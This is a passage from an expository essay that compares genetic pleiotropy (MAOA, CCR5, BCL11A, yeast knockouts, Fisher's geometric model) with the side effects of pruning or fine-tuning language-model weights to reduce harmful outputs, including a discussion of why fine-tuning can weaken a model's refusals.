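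Single weights may also be the wrong thing to classify. Suppose that two weights each add 2 to the score of an insulting word, and that the model chooses the word whenever the score exceeds 1. Deleting either weight leaves a score of 2, so the word still appears, but deleting both lowers the score to zero and removes it. Geneticists call this kind of interaction between genes epistasis. Kaplan and Pigliucci allow that a group of genes could in principle be for a trait when none of its members is, if selection preserved the group for that effect, though they add that biologists knew almost nothing about such groups outside bacteria.

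### How much each claim asserts

In the pruning experiment described in the previous section, Orgad and colleagues made a claim about a set of tens of thousands of weights. Read as a claim about difference-making, it means that setting these weights to zero greatly reduces harmful answers on the prompts they used, which is coherent and fairly modest. It implies nothing about any single weight in the set, or about what else those weights do. It would also be coherent to claim that training kept these weights *because* they helped the model predict harmful text, but that is a claim about the past, and deleting the weights now can support it only indirectly. Deleting a weight could reduce harmful answers even if training didn't keep it for that reason, and training could have kept a weight for that reason even if deleting it now makes no difference to harmful answers.

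An even stronger claim is that certain weights affect harmful answers and nothing else. This makes sense, but one would have to test a great many other behaviors to support it, and a single side effect would refute it. The most natural claim, that certain weights are simply "for toxicity", doesn't make sense because it can't be tested until someone specifies a comparison value, a range of prompts and an agreed way of judging the text.

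Sterelny and Kitcher accepted talk of genes for traits, but they warned against the "perennially tempting" mistake of concluding that, because there are genes for a trait, selection can shape it independently of the organism's other traits. People who edit models can make the same mistake by assuming that once they have found the weights for harmful answers, they can remove those answers and keep everything else. Deleting weight B reduces toxic answers by exactly as much as deleting weight A, but only deleting A keeps everything else.

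## Evidence from genetics: how many traits a gene affects and what gene edits disturb

Geneticists estimate that a typical gene affects anywhere from one to more than ten traits, depending largely on what kind of mutation they study and how they group the traits. They have also observed what happens when a gene stops working in yeast, mice and people, which provides direct evidence about the side effects of changing a single gene.

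### Counting traits

Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, counted the trait groups linked to each gene in four collections of data. They left out genes with no known effect when working out these figures:

| Dataset | What it records | Genes with a known effect | Median trait groups per gene | Genes tied to one group |
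|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Phenotype Ontology | Symptoms of rare diseases, each due to a fault in one gene | 4,999 | 11 | 5.7% |
| Mouse Genome Database | Abnormalities in mice with a mutated gene | 12,834 | 4 | 12.5% |
| pan-UK Biobank | 480 measured quantities in volunteers | 6,469 | 1 | 59.7% |
| FinnGen | 2,493 diseases and related outcomes in Finns | 5,650 | 2 | 40.7% |

The first two datasets mostly record what happens when a gene stops working. The other two record the effects of common differences in DNA, most of which only alter a gene's activity or do nothing. A broken gene therefore looks far more pleiotropic than a slightly altered one. Counts for the same gene also don't agree very well across datasets. The correlation between matching human and mouse genes was 0.26, and there was no significant correlation between the rare-disease data and either of the last two datasets.

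Severity may not be the whole explanation, because the datasets also list different traits. Doctors who examine a child with a rare disease record every abnormality they find, whereas a biobank measures the same traits in everyone. But if severity matters as much as it seems to, that is another reason to try a small change to a weight before setting it to zero.

How traits are grouped matters at least as much. Barbitoff and colleagues cite two earlier analyses of UK Biobank data. One treated traits as separate if they belonged to different medical domains, and found signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the genome. The other, by some of the same researchers, merged traits that tend to occur together in the same people, and found signs of pleiotropy in 5.4 percent of the genome. For example, a variant that raises both body mass and blood pressure is pleiotropic by the first method, because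 one trait is metabolic and the other cardiovascular. The second method would not count it as pleiotropic if the two measurements were correlated closely enough to end up in one cluster.

Merging correlated traits is meant to remove mediated pleiotropy, but traits can also be correlated because one gene affects both directly. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* distinguished these cases in yeast. It first measured how features of cell shape vary together among genetically identical cells, whose differences can't be genetic. It then tested whether genetic variants followed those existing relationships or imposed new ones, and found many examples of both. One could similarly check whether rudeness and brevity already vary together across an unedited language model's answers before attributing a change in both to an edit.

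Even with the grouping settled, the counts err in both directions. Paaby and Gibson (2016), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, point out that studies can't count traits they don't measure, and that the need to detect several effects at once biases them against finding pleiotropy. If a gene affects two traits and a study has an independent, even chance of detecting each effect, it will detect both only a quarter of the time. Counts can also be too high. Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, show that long genes look more pleiotropic than they are. A long gene has more places where a disabling mutation can occur, so more people carry one, and researchers can detect the gene's effects on more traits.

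Spence and colleagues also suggest a better question than how many traits a gene affects. They define a gene's *importance* for a trait as the square of its effect on that trait, and its *specificity* as that importance divided by the gene's total importance for all traits that matter to survival and reproduction, in suitable units:

specificity for trait 1 = γ₁² / (γ₁² + γ₂² + γ₃² + …)

Here γ₁ is the effect on trait 1 of disabling the gene, γ₂ the effect on trait 2, and so on. For example, a gene with an effect of 2 on height and 0.5 on each of four other traits would have an importance of 4 for height and a specificity of 4/5, or 0.8. A second gene with an effect of 3 on all five traits would have a higher importance for height, 9, but a specificity of only 9/45, or 0.2. The first is the better candidate for "a gene for height", although disabling the second would change height more.

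In practice, the two measures rank genes differently. The burden test, a common method, compares people who carry a disabling mutation in a gene with people who don't. Natural selection keeps such mutations rare in genes that affect many important traits, so there are few carriers, and the test favors genes specific to the trait over genes important to it. A ranking of weights by their effect on toxic answers has the opposite problem. Pleiotropic weights are no harder to test than others, so weights like the invented weight C in the previous section will rank near the top.

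### Modular, universal and omnigenic models

The damage from disabling a gene depends on which traits the gene affects, as well as how many. If a gene affects five traits that are all aspects of the skeleton, disabling it damages only the skeleton. Under *modular pleiotropy*, genes mostly affect groups of related traits like these, whereas under *universal pleiotropy*, every gene affects every trait, if only slightly.

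The *omnigenic model* is closer to the second view. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) proposed it in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* to explain why the variants associated with a trait are found almost everywhere in the genome. They estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect human height. A typical variant was associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimeters, about a tenth of the typical difference for variants that earlier studies had identified.

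In the model proposed by Boyle and colleagues, a modest number of *core genes* affect a trait directly. But genes regulate one another in such a dense network that any gene active in the relevant tissue is only a few steps from a core gene, and so has some small effect on the trait. These *peripheral genes* may outnumber core genes by a hundred to one, so together they account for most of the inherited differences between people. The model also implies what the researchers call network pleiotropy, in which a variant affects several traits because the traits all depend on the same cells, even if none causes another.

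The original omnigenic model connects a gene only to traits that depend on tissues where the gene is active. A gene that is inactive in the brain should therefore contribute little to schizophrenia, and the data that Boyle and colleagues examined support this. Barbitoff and colleagues treat the omnigenic model as another name for universal pleiotropy, which is a broader claim.

Measured effects support the modular view. Barbitoff and colleagues gave each dataset a modularity score, which is higher when the links between genes and traits fall into separate clusters. All four datasets scored higher than shuffled versions of the same data. The scores were about 0.5 in the two biobanks but only 0.12 in the rare-disease data and 0.21 in the mice, so disabling a gene outright seems more likely to affect traits in different modules. Gouy (2026), in *The interaction of biological network topology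 and mutation effects*, cites a large experiment in which reducing a gene's activity measurably affected other genes in only about 41 percent of cases. In Gouy's view, modules limit how far a disturbance spreads, which refines the omnigenic model without refuting it.

But the modules don't always match the groups a biologist would define in advance. In one fruit-fly study that Gouy reviews, genes with a shared function formed a group with shared effects in only about 38 percent of cases. A researcher who labels some neurons "the toxicity module" because they respond to similar text should therefore check that removing them has similar effects.

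All this evidence concerns effects large enough to detect, so universal pleiotropy with minute effects would look much the same. Paaby and Gibson think the disagreement is about whether such effects matter. Enough small effects can add up to something that matters. Boyle and colleagues calculate that if 100,000 variants each changed height by 0.15 millimeters, making the taller version of each one half a percentage point more common could raise average height by 15 centimeters. Similarly, an edit to tens of thousands of weights could do noticeable damage if its small side effects mostly pointed in the same direction.

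A mutation's effects can also be small in the conditions tested but large in others. In *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020) studied hundreds of yeast mutants that had adapted to a shortage of glucose. A few underlying traits were enough to predict how well the mutants grew in similar conditions, but traits that had hardly mattered there could matter a great deal in very different conditions. Similarly, a safety edit that seems to have few side effects on prompts like those used to design it could have large ones on very different prompts.

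### Side effects that depend on the other genes

An earlier section described an experiment in which deleting one yeast gene, *HAP4*, had many effects that seemed unrelated to its normal work. In *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* (2024), Liu, Liu and colleagues deleted 100 genes for transcription factors, which are proteins that regulate other genes. They deleted the genes one at a time in each of two yeast strains whose DNA differs by about 0.5 percent.

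In the first strain, a deletion changed the activity of between 1 and 633 other genes, with a median of 37. For the typical deletion, only 15 percent of those changes also appeared in the second strain. The researchers sorted the yeast's genes into 61 groups, each made up of genes whose activity rises and falls together, and counted how many groups each deletion disturbed. The median was 16, but it fell to 3 when they counted only the changes that both strains shared. The overlap in cell shape was also limited, though less so, with a median of 29.8 percent of the measured features that a deletion altered changing in both strains.

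The shared changes were also more closely related to the deleted gene's known function. About 10.8 percent of them involved a gene that the missing protein is known to regulate directly, compared with 1 percent of the unshared changes, roughly the rate expected by chance. Part of the mismatch between strains may come from the cutoff for counting a change, since an effect can fall just above it in one strain and just below it in the other. But Liu and colleagues tried several cutoffs, and the unshared effects remained more widely scattered than the shared ones.

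Evolution seems to remove such side effects. Among natural variants that influence gene activity, about half of the 318 older ones affected two or more genes, compared with about 60 percent of the 385 newer ones. Either selection reduces a variant's side effects over time, or variants with many side effects die out sooner. Transcription factors probably have more side effects than most genes, so the totals may not apply to other kinds of gene.

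If networks behave similarly, a list of the side effects of deleting weights from one model may be largely wrong for its next version, even when the intended effect carries over. The damage may also be repairable. *Beyond Mendel* describes a study of 180 yeast genotypes that grew poorly after losing a gene. About two-thirds returned to nearly normal growth after gaining mutations elsewhere in the genome. A little further training might restore an edited model's lost abilities in the same way, though it could just as well restore the behavior that the edit removed.

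### Splitting a gene's effects into functions

Disabling a gene can have many effects, which may come from many separate functions or only a few. In *Sparse dictionary learning recovers pleiotropy from human cell fitness screens*, Pan, Kwon and colleagues (2021) tried to tell these cases apart from growth data alone. They used measurements of how disabling each of 2,921 genes changed the growth of 675 cancer cell lines. Each gene therefore has a profile of 675 numbers, which are large where the cells need the gene and close to zero where they don't.

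Their method, called Webster, looks for 220 basic profiles such that each gene's profile is approximately a weighted sum of at most four of them. In matrix form:

Y ≈ D × X

Y holds the measurements, with 675 rows for cell lines and 2,921 columns for genes. D, the *dictionary*, has 675 rows and 220 columns, one for each basic profile. X has 220 rows and 2,921 columns and lists how much of each basic profile goes into each gene, with at most four nonzero entries per column. The program adjusts D and X to make the error small, while favoring solutions in which genes with similar profiles share functions. The researchers compared the basic profiles with the biological literature only after this step, and about nine in ten matched a known function.

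The gene *SHOC2*, for example, takes part in signals that make cells grow, and the method split its profile into four functions. The two largest, with shares of 0.9 and 0.8, are signals from overactive forms of the genes *KRAS* and *NRAS*. The other two, with shares of 0.2 each, are signals through two kinds of receptor, EGFR and FGFR. Each of the four signals drives only some cancers. *SHOC2* appears to have four effects because all four signals pass through it. Someone who tested it only in cancers driven by KRAS would have linked it only to KRAS.

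Of the genes that the method approximated well, 53 percent had a substantial share in at least two functions. A simpler method that assigned each gene exactly one function had a larger error (1.88 against 1.17) and matched known groups of genes less well. Methods that let every gene draw on every function had the smallest errors, but their components were harder to interpret.

Researchers use closely related methods on neural networks. They record the activity of many neurons on many pieces of text, and approximate each pattern of activity as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. The dictionary for a network usually has more entries than there are neurons, because of superposition, whereas Webster's has far fewer entries than there are genes. More importantly, Pan and colleagues decomposed the *effects of removing* genes, while the usual method for networks decomposes activity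 in an intact network, so the features it finds may have no effect on the behavior of interest. In both cases the researchers impose the sparseness. Webster's results are not evidence that genes have at most four functions, because Pan and colleagues set that limit.

### MAOA, the "warrior gene"

The closest genetic equivalent of "weights for harmful answers" is probably a gene for violence, which many people once thought existed. In 1993, Han Brunner and colleagues described a Dutch family in which a mutation had disabled the gene *MAOA*. The gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, norepinephrine and dopamine, which carry signals between nerve cells. Fourteen men in the family were affected, and several had been violent. But people without the enzyme can also have sleep disturbances, flushing, headaches, diarrhea and a lower than average IQ, as one might expect if several chemical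 signals build up throughout the body.

Such mutations are extremely rare. Roughly a third of men of European descent carry a different variant, which makes the gene less active and which newspapers call the "warrior gene". In 2002, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that maltreated boys were more likely to become antisocial if they had this variant. *Gene–environment interaction of monoamine oxidase A in relation to antisocial behaviour* (Nilsson, Åslund and colleagues, 2018) reports that pooled analyses in 2006 and 2014 confirmed the finding. *Neurobiology of Aggression* reports that another pooled analysis, of 31 follow-up studies, found that the variant had a "modest" overall effect on antisocial behavior.

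The underlying studies are not very solid. *Genetics of child aggression, a systematic review* found 67 studies that tested a gene chosen in advance, 17 of them on *MAOA*. Many of the 67 had fewer than 500 participants, and researchers disagreed about which versions of *MAOA* to count as low-activity. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain outside the original setting. *Forensic Value of Genetic Variants Associated with Anti-Social Behavior* cites a link between the *high*-activity version and criminal behavior in girls at psychosocial risk. *Candidate gene-environment interactions in substance abuse* includes seven studies of substance use, of which three linked higher risk to the low-activity version and three to the high-activity version.

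Geneticists have since begun searching the whole genome without choosing a gene first. Medical Xpress' *Antisocial behaviour mainly a consequence of gene interactions* (2017) reports that, after one such study of antisocial behavior, the researchers expected larger samples to reveal variants with small effects. They also said that environmental influences such as childhood trauma matter at least as much.

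The claim about *MAOA* had some truth to it. Mice without the gene are more aggressive, so it does affect aggression. But disabling a gene completely is a much larger change than carrying a less active version of it, so we can't infer much about the size of the second effect from the first. Lawyers blurred this distinction. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Bad Behavior Blend*, one defendant's lawyers argued that a "warrior gene" variant had left him unable to control violent impulses. Some courts have accepted such test results as evidence and even reduced charges or sentences. But a third of men carry the variant and very few of them commit such an act, so the variant can't explain much about why someone does.

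### CCR5, a useful deletion with a cost elsewhere

*CCR5* is a more encouraging case for anyone hoping to delete a part and lose only something harmful. The gene encodes a receptor on white blood cells that helps direct them to sites of infection. Most strains of HIV also use this receptor to enter cells. About 1 percent of people of northern European descent have two copies of a version called Δ32, which lacks 32 letters of DNA and produces no working receptor. Several groups showed in 1996 that these people are highly resistant to HIV, though not to the rarer strains that use a different receptor. They also seemed healthy, which suggested that people could do without the gene.

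The best-supported harm from the deletion involves West Nile virus. In 2006, William Glass and colleagues found that people with two copies of the deletion were several times as common among American patients with symptoms of the infection as in the general population. Earlier experiments in mice suggest a likely reason, because too few white blood cells reached the infected brains of mice without the gene. Later work on blood donors suggested that the deletion makes people more likely to fall ill from the virus, but not more likely to catch it.

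Other reported harms have weaker support. In June 2019, Xinzhu Wei and Rasmus Nielsen reported that people in the UK Biobank with two copies of the deletion were 21 percent more likely to die before age 76. They retracted the paper that October because the genetic test had missed some people with two copies. Other teams then found no effect on lifespan with better data. A small study had also linked the deletion to fatal influenza, but later small studies did not confirm this.

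The deletion has at least one fairly well-established harm and several others for which the evidence weakened on closer study. The established harm appears only where West Nile virus is present, and the virus did not reach North America until 1999. A careful study of carriers in New York in 1990 would therefore have missed it.

In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose *CCR5* genes he had edited when they were embryos. The edits differed from the natural deletion, and nobody had studied their effects in people. The health of people with the natural deletion was therefore only indirect evidence that the edits were safe. The editing also risked damage elsewhere in the genome.

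### BCL11A, an edit to a switch

Deleting the gene *BCL11A* throughout the body would be very harmful, because its protein helps immune cells and the brain to develop. Mice without the gene die soon after birth, and children with only one working copy usually have an intellectual disability. But the protein also shuts down production of fetal hemoglobin, the form that carries oxygen before birth. People with sickle-cell disease would be much better off if they kept making fetal hemoglobin, because it doesn't contain the faulty component and keeps red blood cells from deforming.

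The solution was to edit one of the gene's enhancers rather than the gene itself. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, and a gene active in several tissues often has separate enhancers for each. In 2013, Daniel Bauer and colleagues identified an enhancer required for *BCL11A* activity in developing red blood cells. When they deleted the matching stretch in mouse cells, *BCL11A* activity fell sharply in cells of the red-blood line but remained intact in a line of immune cells. Spence and colleagues describe the general principle that a variant can be specific to one trait even when the gene it acts on is highly pleiotropic, provided the variant changes the gene's activity only in the relevant cells.

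Regulators in Britain and the United States approved the resulting treatment, exagamglogene autotemcel (sold as Casgevy), in late 2023. Doctors collect a patient's blood-forming stem cells, a laboratory cuts the enhancer with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and doctors return the cells to the patient. Because only blood-forming cells are edited, the gene is unchanged in the brain. The edited cells also give rise to immune cells, but the gene keeps working in those because it does not depend on this enhancer there.

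Haydar Frangoul and colleagues published the main sickle-cell results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. Of the 30 patients they had followed for long enough, 29 went at least 12 months in a row without a severe pain crisis. All had had at least two a year before treatment. In a parallel trial for beta thalassemia, another hemoglobin disorder, 32 of 35 patients no longer needed regular transfusions. Neither trial had an untreated comparison group, but improvement on this scale would be very unlikely without treatment.

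Most of the known harm comes from delivering the edit. Patients first need strong chemotherapy to make room for the edited cells, which temporarily leaves them open to infection and bleeding and may make them infertile. One participant in the sickle-cell trial died of respiratory failure after catching Covid-19. CRISPR may also cut DNA at similar sequences elsewhere. Samuele Cancellieri and colleagues showed in 2023 that a variant found mainly in people of African ancestry creates one such site for the guide molecule used in this treatment. Any effect of cutting there would be spurious pleiotropy, because it would come from outside *BCL11A*. Regulators asked for 15 years of follow-up because some consequences, such as cancers, could take that long to appear.

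### Where the comparison with networks fails

An ordinary weight has no switch that turns it on for some inputs and off for others. It is the same number whether the model is writing a threat or a recipe, although it may have no effect on a particular input if the neuron it feeds stays at zero. The closest equivalent of the *BCL11A* edit would be a change that takes effect only on certain inputs, and someone would have to build that into the network.

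Humans have about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for proteins, while even a modest language model has billions of weights. In number, weights are closer to the three billion letters of human DNA than to genes. Changing one letter usually has no noticeable effect, and the same is probably true of most weights. A group of weights that work together may be a better counterpart of a gene, but networks don't come divided into such groups.

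Another difference is that a finished network no longer develops. A mouse born without *MAOA* had altered serotonin levels while its brain was forming, and *Neurobiology of Aggression* reports that using drugs to block the enzyme it encodes during development also makes rodents more aggressive. The adult behavior may result from how the brain developed rather than from what the enzyme does in adults. A weight deleted after training was present while the other weights were trained, so deleting it is more like disabling a gene in an adult. Deleting the weight early in training would be closer to the mouse experiment, because the other weights would then be trained without it.

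The effects of a gene or a weight can depend on the environment, but a model's environment is far easier to control. Paaby and Gibson describe a study of nematode worms in which 59 percent of 308 variants that influenced distant genes did so only at particular temperatures. Many genes show no obvious effect when deleted in a laboratory, and *Beyond Mendel* notes that more effects usually appear as researchers try more realistic conditions. A model's environment is mainly text, so researchers can test the original and edited models on the same million prompts, with the same random seed for choosing words, although they can't test every prompt that people will write.

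Researchers studying a neural network can also delete any weight, measure any behavior, restore the weight exactly and start again, with no risk of cutting a similar weight by mistake. In human genetics, researchers mostly have to rely on naturally occurring mutations, and even large laboratory experiments have narrow limits. *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (Ota, Spence and colleagues, 2025) used data from an experiment that reduced the activity of 9,498 genes, one per cell. All the cells came from a single leukemia line, and the results were useful mainly for traits of red blood cells, with some exceptions related to cell growth.

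But testing the weights of an eight-billion-weight model one at a time would take about 250 years on one machine, at one second per weight, and there are some 32 billion billion pairs of weights that might interact. A single gradient calculation estimates the effect of a small change to each weight, but it is less reliable for larger changes, such as setting a weight to zero, and it doesn't show how deletions combine. Ota and colleagues had a similar difficulty with fewer than 10,000 genes. They judged that they probably couldn't produce a complete map of which gene regulates which from their data, and analyzed 60 groups of genes instead.

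## Theory: why trained networks share parts and what an edit then costs

Testing every weight is impractical, so it would help to predict when an edit is likely to have side effects. That depends largely on how many functions each part serves, and there are good reasons to expect training to give most parts several.

### Too many features for the space

Text has far more features than a network has neurons. Suppose a network has only one number in which to store two features, each with a strength between 0 (absent) and 1. It could store one feature and ignore the other. Or it could store the first strength minus the second, and treat a positive result as the first feature and a negative result as the second. This recovers the feature's strength exactly when only one feature is present. But if both are present, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, the stored number is 0.5, and the network wrongly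 recovers 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

Sharing the number works better than ignoring one feature when the two rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 5 percent of texts, both appear in only one text in 400. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is about 0.0008 if the features share the number and about 0.016 if the network ignores one and always guesses its average. If both features were present in every text, sharing would be worse, with an error of 0.33 against 0.08 for ignoring one.

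Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and reconstruct the list. When a network compressed five features into two numbers and the features were nearly always present, it represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each appeared in only 5 percent of inputs, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. This is called superposition, and it requires a nonlinear step, such as turning negative sums into zero, to filter out some of the interference between features. Purely linear networks never benefited from it.

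In these networks, the less important features were the first to overlap with others. Some kinds of harmful content are rare in training text, so one might expect the features for them to overlap too. Overlap interferes least when the two features seldom occur together. If that holds in real models, a feature for threats might overlap with one for, say, chemical names. Removing the threat feature could then impair how the model handles chemical names, and tests on text resembling threats would miss the damage.

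Weights also have limited space. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) proposed that connections between features interfere with one another when they have to pass through too few numbers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* builds on this idea and examines a one-layer model that reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model describes each token with 256 numbers, which have to help score 4,096 possible next tokens, so changing one of the 256 shifts all 4,096 scores.

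The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection seems to be a by-product of the compression, and it did little harm because other signals outweighed it. An edit that weakened those signals could let it affect the model's output. Listing all such connections takes about 331 million numbers, although the model has only 2.9 million weights. Many of the connections hardly matter, since removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by just 0.01, but even the helpful ones outnumber the weights.

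### Skills that many tasks need

A larger network would need less superposition, but it would still share parts wherever different tasks require the same skill. A threatening letter and a letter of condolence both require grammar, for example. The gradient adds up contributions from all the training text, so almost every sentence pushes the weights that support general grammar in a useful direction. Separate weights for the grammar of threats would improve only when the model was trained on threats, and by then the general weights would already handle most of that grammar.

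Yeast has many genes of this kind. Zhang gives the example of *HIS7*, whose protein uses a single chemical activity to help make both histidine, which is used in proteins, and purines, which are used in DNA. In a 2006 comparison, He and Zhang found that yeast genes that mattered in more environments took part in more of the cell's processes but had no more molecular functions than other genes. Most pleiotropy in yeast may therefore come from one activity with many uses. If the same is true of networks, a more precise edit to the shared part won't help much, because that part has only one function. The edit would have to act where the calculation for threats diverges from the calculation for other letters.

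### Deleting one of two overlapping features

The interference caused by superposition is easy to calculate when features are directions. Let **u** be the direction for insults and **v** the direction for legal language, both of length 1. Their cosine, **u**·**v**, measures how much they overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose it is 0.3.

Deleting **u** means removing from every pattern of activity the part that lies along **u**. A pattern consisting only of legal language, **v**, becomes **v** − 0.3**u**. Later layers that look for legal language along **v** now find

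**v** · (**v** − 0.3**u**) = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91

so 91 percent of the signal remains. In general the loss is the square of the cosine, which makes small overlaps very cheap. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, and deleting one costs the other about 0.02 percent.

Other features lose more of their signal when the overlaps are larger or when an editor deletes many directions. In the pentagon, deleting one feature leaves its two neighbors with 90 percent of their signal, but the two features on the far side, whose cosine with it is −0.81, keep only about 35 percent. If an editor deletes ten directions at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of 0.3 with legal language, only 10 percent of the legal signal remains.

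The deletion also has the benefit of removing a false reading. Before it, a text full of insults but with no legal language would have produced a reading of 0.3 for legal language, and afterwards the reading is zero. Removing one feature can therefore weaken another while also preventing false readings of it.

### The cost of a small edit

Most edits change weights rather than deleting a direction, and their side effects can be estimated from the loss on some other task, say translation. Take a single weight. Let g be the slope of the translation loss as the weight increases, and h the curvature, meaning how fast that slope itself changes. After the weight has moved by d, the slope is about g + hd, so the average slope along the way is g + ½hd. Multiplying by the distance gives the change in the loss:

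change in loss ≈ gd + ½hd²

With many weights, d becomes a list of changes, g becomes the gradient, and the curvature becomes a matrix H, with a row and a column for each weight:

change in loss ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The entries off the diagonal of H describe how moving one weight changes the slope for another. They matter a great deal. Suppose the gradient is zero, two weights each have a curvature of 4, and the entry linking them is 3:

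| Edit | Rise in translation loss |
|---|---|
| Lower one weight by 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Lower both by 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Lower one by 0.1 and raise the other by 0.075 | 0.009 |

Lowering both weights does more than twice as much damage as lowering one, because when only one is lowered, the other can partly make up for it. For the same reason, adjusting the other weight to compensate removes more than half of the damage from lowering the first.

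### Why curvature usually matters most

Assuming a zero gradient is fairly reasonable because training keeps adjusting the weights to lower the loss, so after a long run the gradient should be small. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this argument to explain why fine-tuning damages earlier abilities. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it only to abilities that small changes to the weights could barely improve. In these cases, the curvature term accounts for nearly all the damage, so the damage grows with the square of the edit's size and depends heavily on its direction.

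Watts and colleagues also tested the idea. They pretrained models with 60 million weights, some in the ordinary way and some with a method that reduces curvature by keeping the loss low under small, unfavorable changes to the weights. Then they fine-tuned both kinds on computer code until both performed equally well on it. The loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.5 in the ordinary model and 0.1 in the flatter one. The curvature formula predicted the damage only roughly, usually overestimating it, and the error grew with larger fine-tuning steps and longer pretraining. Curvature also rose during pretraining, so an edit of the same size may damage a better-trained model more.

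The gradient term isn't always zero. Training minimizes the average loss over all text, so the gradients for individual tasks can cancel out without each being zero. Suppose that raising a weight increases the loss at a rate of 0.9 on a tenth of the text and reduces it at a rate of 0.1 on the rest. The average rate is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0, so training doesn't change the weight, but even a tiny increase raises the loss on the rarer text. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) trained models from three families on one text-classification task after another, and emphasizes that the gradient term for an old task can have either sign. Training programs usually add part of their previous steps to each new one, and sometimes the new task's gradient protected an old ability while the carried-over steps damaged it.

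When the gradient for a harmful behavior isn't zero, a small edit can reduce harmful answers roughly in proportion to its size, whereas the damage to well-learned abilities is proportional to the square of its size. Halving the edit keeps half the benefit and a quarter of the damage, which is a reason to prefer many small changes to a few large ones, at least where the formula applies.

Setting a weight to zero is often too large a change for its effect to be estimated from slope and curvature. For example, the output of the neuron in the first section has a kink where the weighted sum crosses zero, and the slope and curvature on one side of the kink can't be used to predict the output on the other.

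### Random edits and real ones

If the loss curves sharply along only a few directions, a random edit will mostly miss them. Suppose a model has a million weights, and its loss on safety examples has a curvature of 100 along 1,000 directions and zero along the rest. A random edit of length 0.1 raises that loss by 0.0005 on average. An edit of the same length confined to those 1,000 directions raises it by 0.5, a thousand times as much.

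Fine-tuning a model on something unrelated to safety, such as math problems, often weakens its refusals, even though by this reasoning it should be harmless. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. Fine-tuning steps follow the gradient of the new task, so they aren't random. That gradient also changes direction as the weights move, so a path that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can bend toward them. If it does, the distance traveled in those directions grows with the square of training time and the damage grows with the square of that distance, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

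Springer and colleagues call this decline inevitable, but their proof covers only the early part of fine-tuning and assumes that the path bends the wrong way. Measuring the bend in a real model would take too much computation, so they tested a simpler prediction, that fine-tuning does more harm the more its total change overlaps with the sensitive directions. In two small models and with seven datasets, the overlap distinguished the datasets that made models much more harmful from the milder ones, with one exception. It did not work well for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources because it restricts the form of the changes. These results are decent evidence that direction matters, but the evidence for the factor of 16 is still thin.

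### Fisher's geometric model

Biologists have had a theory of random edits since 1930, when the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher asked how often a random mutation would improve an organism. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) describes his model, which represents an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of n traits. The optimum, the best possible combination of traits, is another point at distance z. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, which changes nearly every trait a little. The mutation is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

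If the mutation makes an angle θ with the direction of the optimum, the new squared distance is

z² − 2zr cos θ + r²

This is smaller than z² only if cos θ is greater than r/2z. In a space with many dimensions, the cosine of a random angle is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The probability of an improvement is therefore about

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With r = 0.2 and z = 1, the cosine has to exceed 0.1, and this becomes less and less likely as traits are added:

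| Traits (n) | Typical size of the cosine | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.0008 |

Smaller mutations are more likely to be beneficial. With 1,000 traits and r = 0.02, the probability rises to 0.38, and it approaches one half as r shrinks toward zero. Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds by very small changes. The geneticist Motoo Kimura later pointed out that small improvements are more likely than large ones to disappear from a population by chance, so mutations of intermediate size may contribute most to adaptation.

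Fisher's model is closely related to the formula for how an edit changes the loss. If half the squared distance to the optimum is treated as a loss, a mutation of size r at distance z from the optimum changes it by −zr cos θ + ½r², where θ is the angle between the mutation and the direction to the optimum. The first term is the gradient term and the second is the curvature term, with a curvature of 1 in every direction. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses the same result, that a random mutation of size r raises the loss by ½r² on average. Adding traits doesn't change this average, but it makes helpful mutations rarer.

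At n = 1,000, finding one improvement takes about 1,300 random edits, whereas an edit aimed straight at the optimum reduces the distance from 1 to 0.8 however many traits there are. An engineer can find that direction with one gradient calculation if the loss includes everything the engineer cares about. If it doesn't, the edit may also move the model sideways, in traits that nobody tested. Every test would then show an improvement, but a sideways movement of more than 0.6 would leave the model farther from the optimum than it began, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

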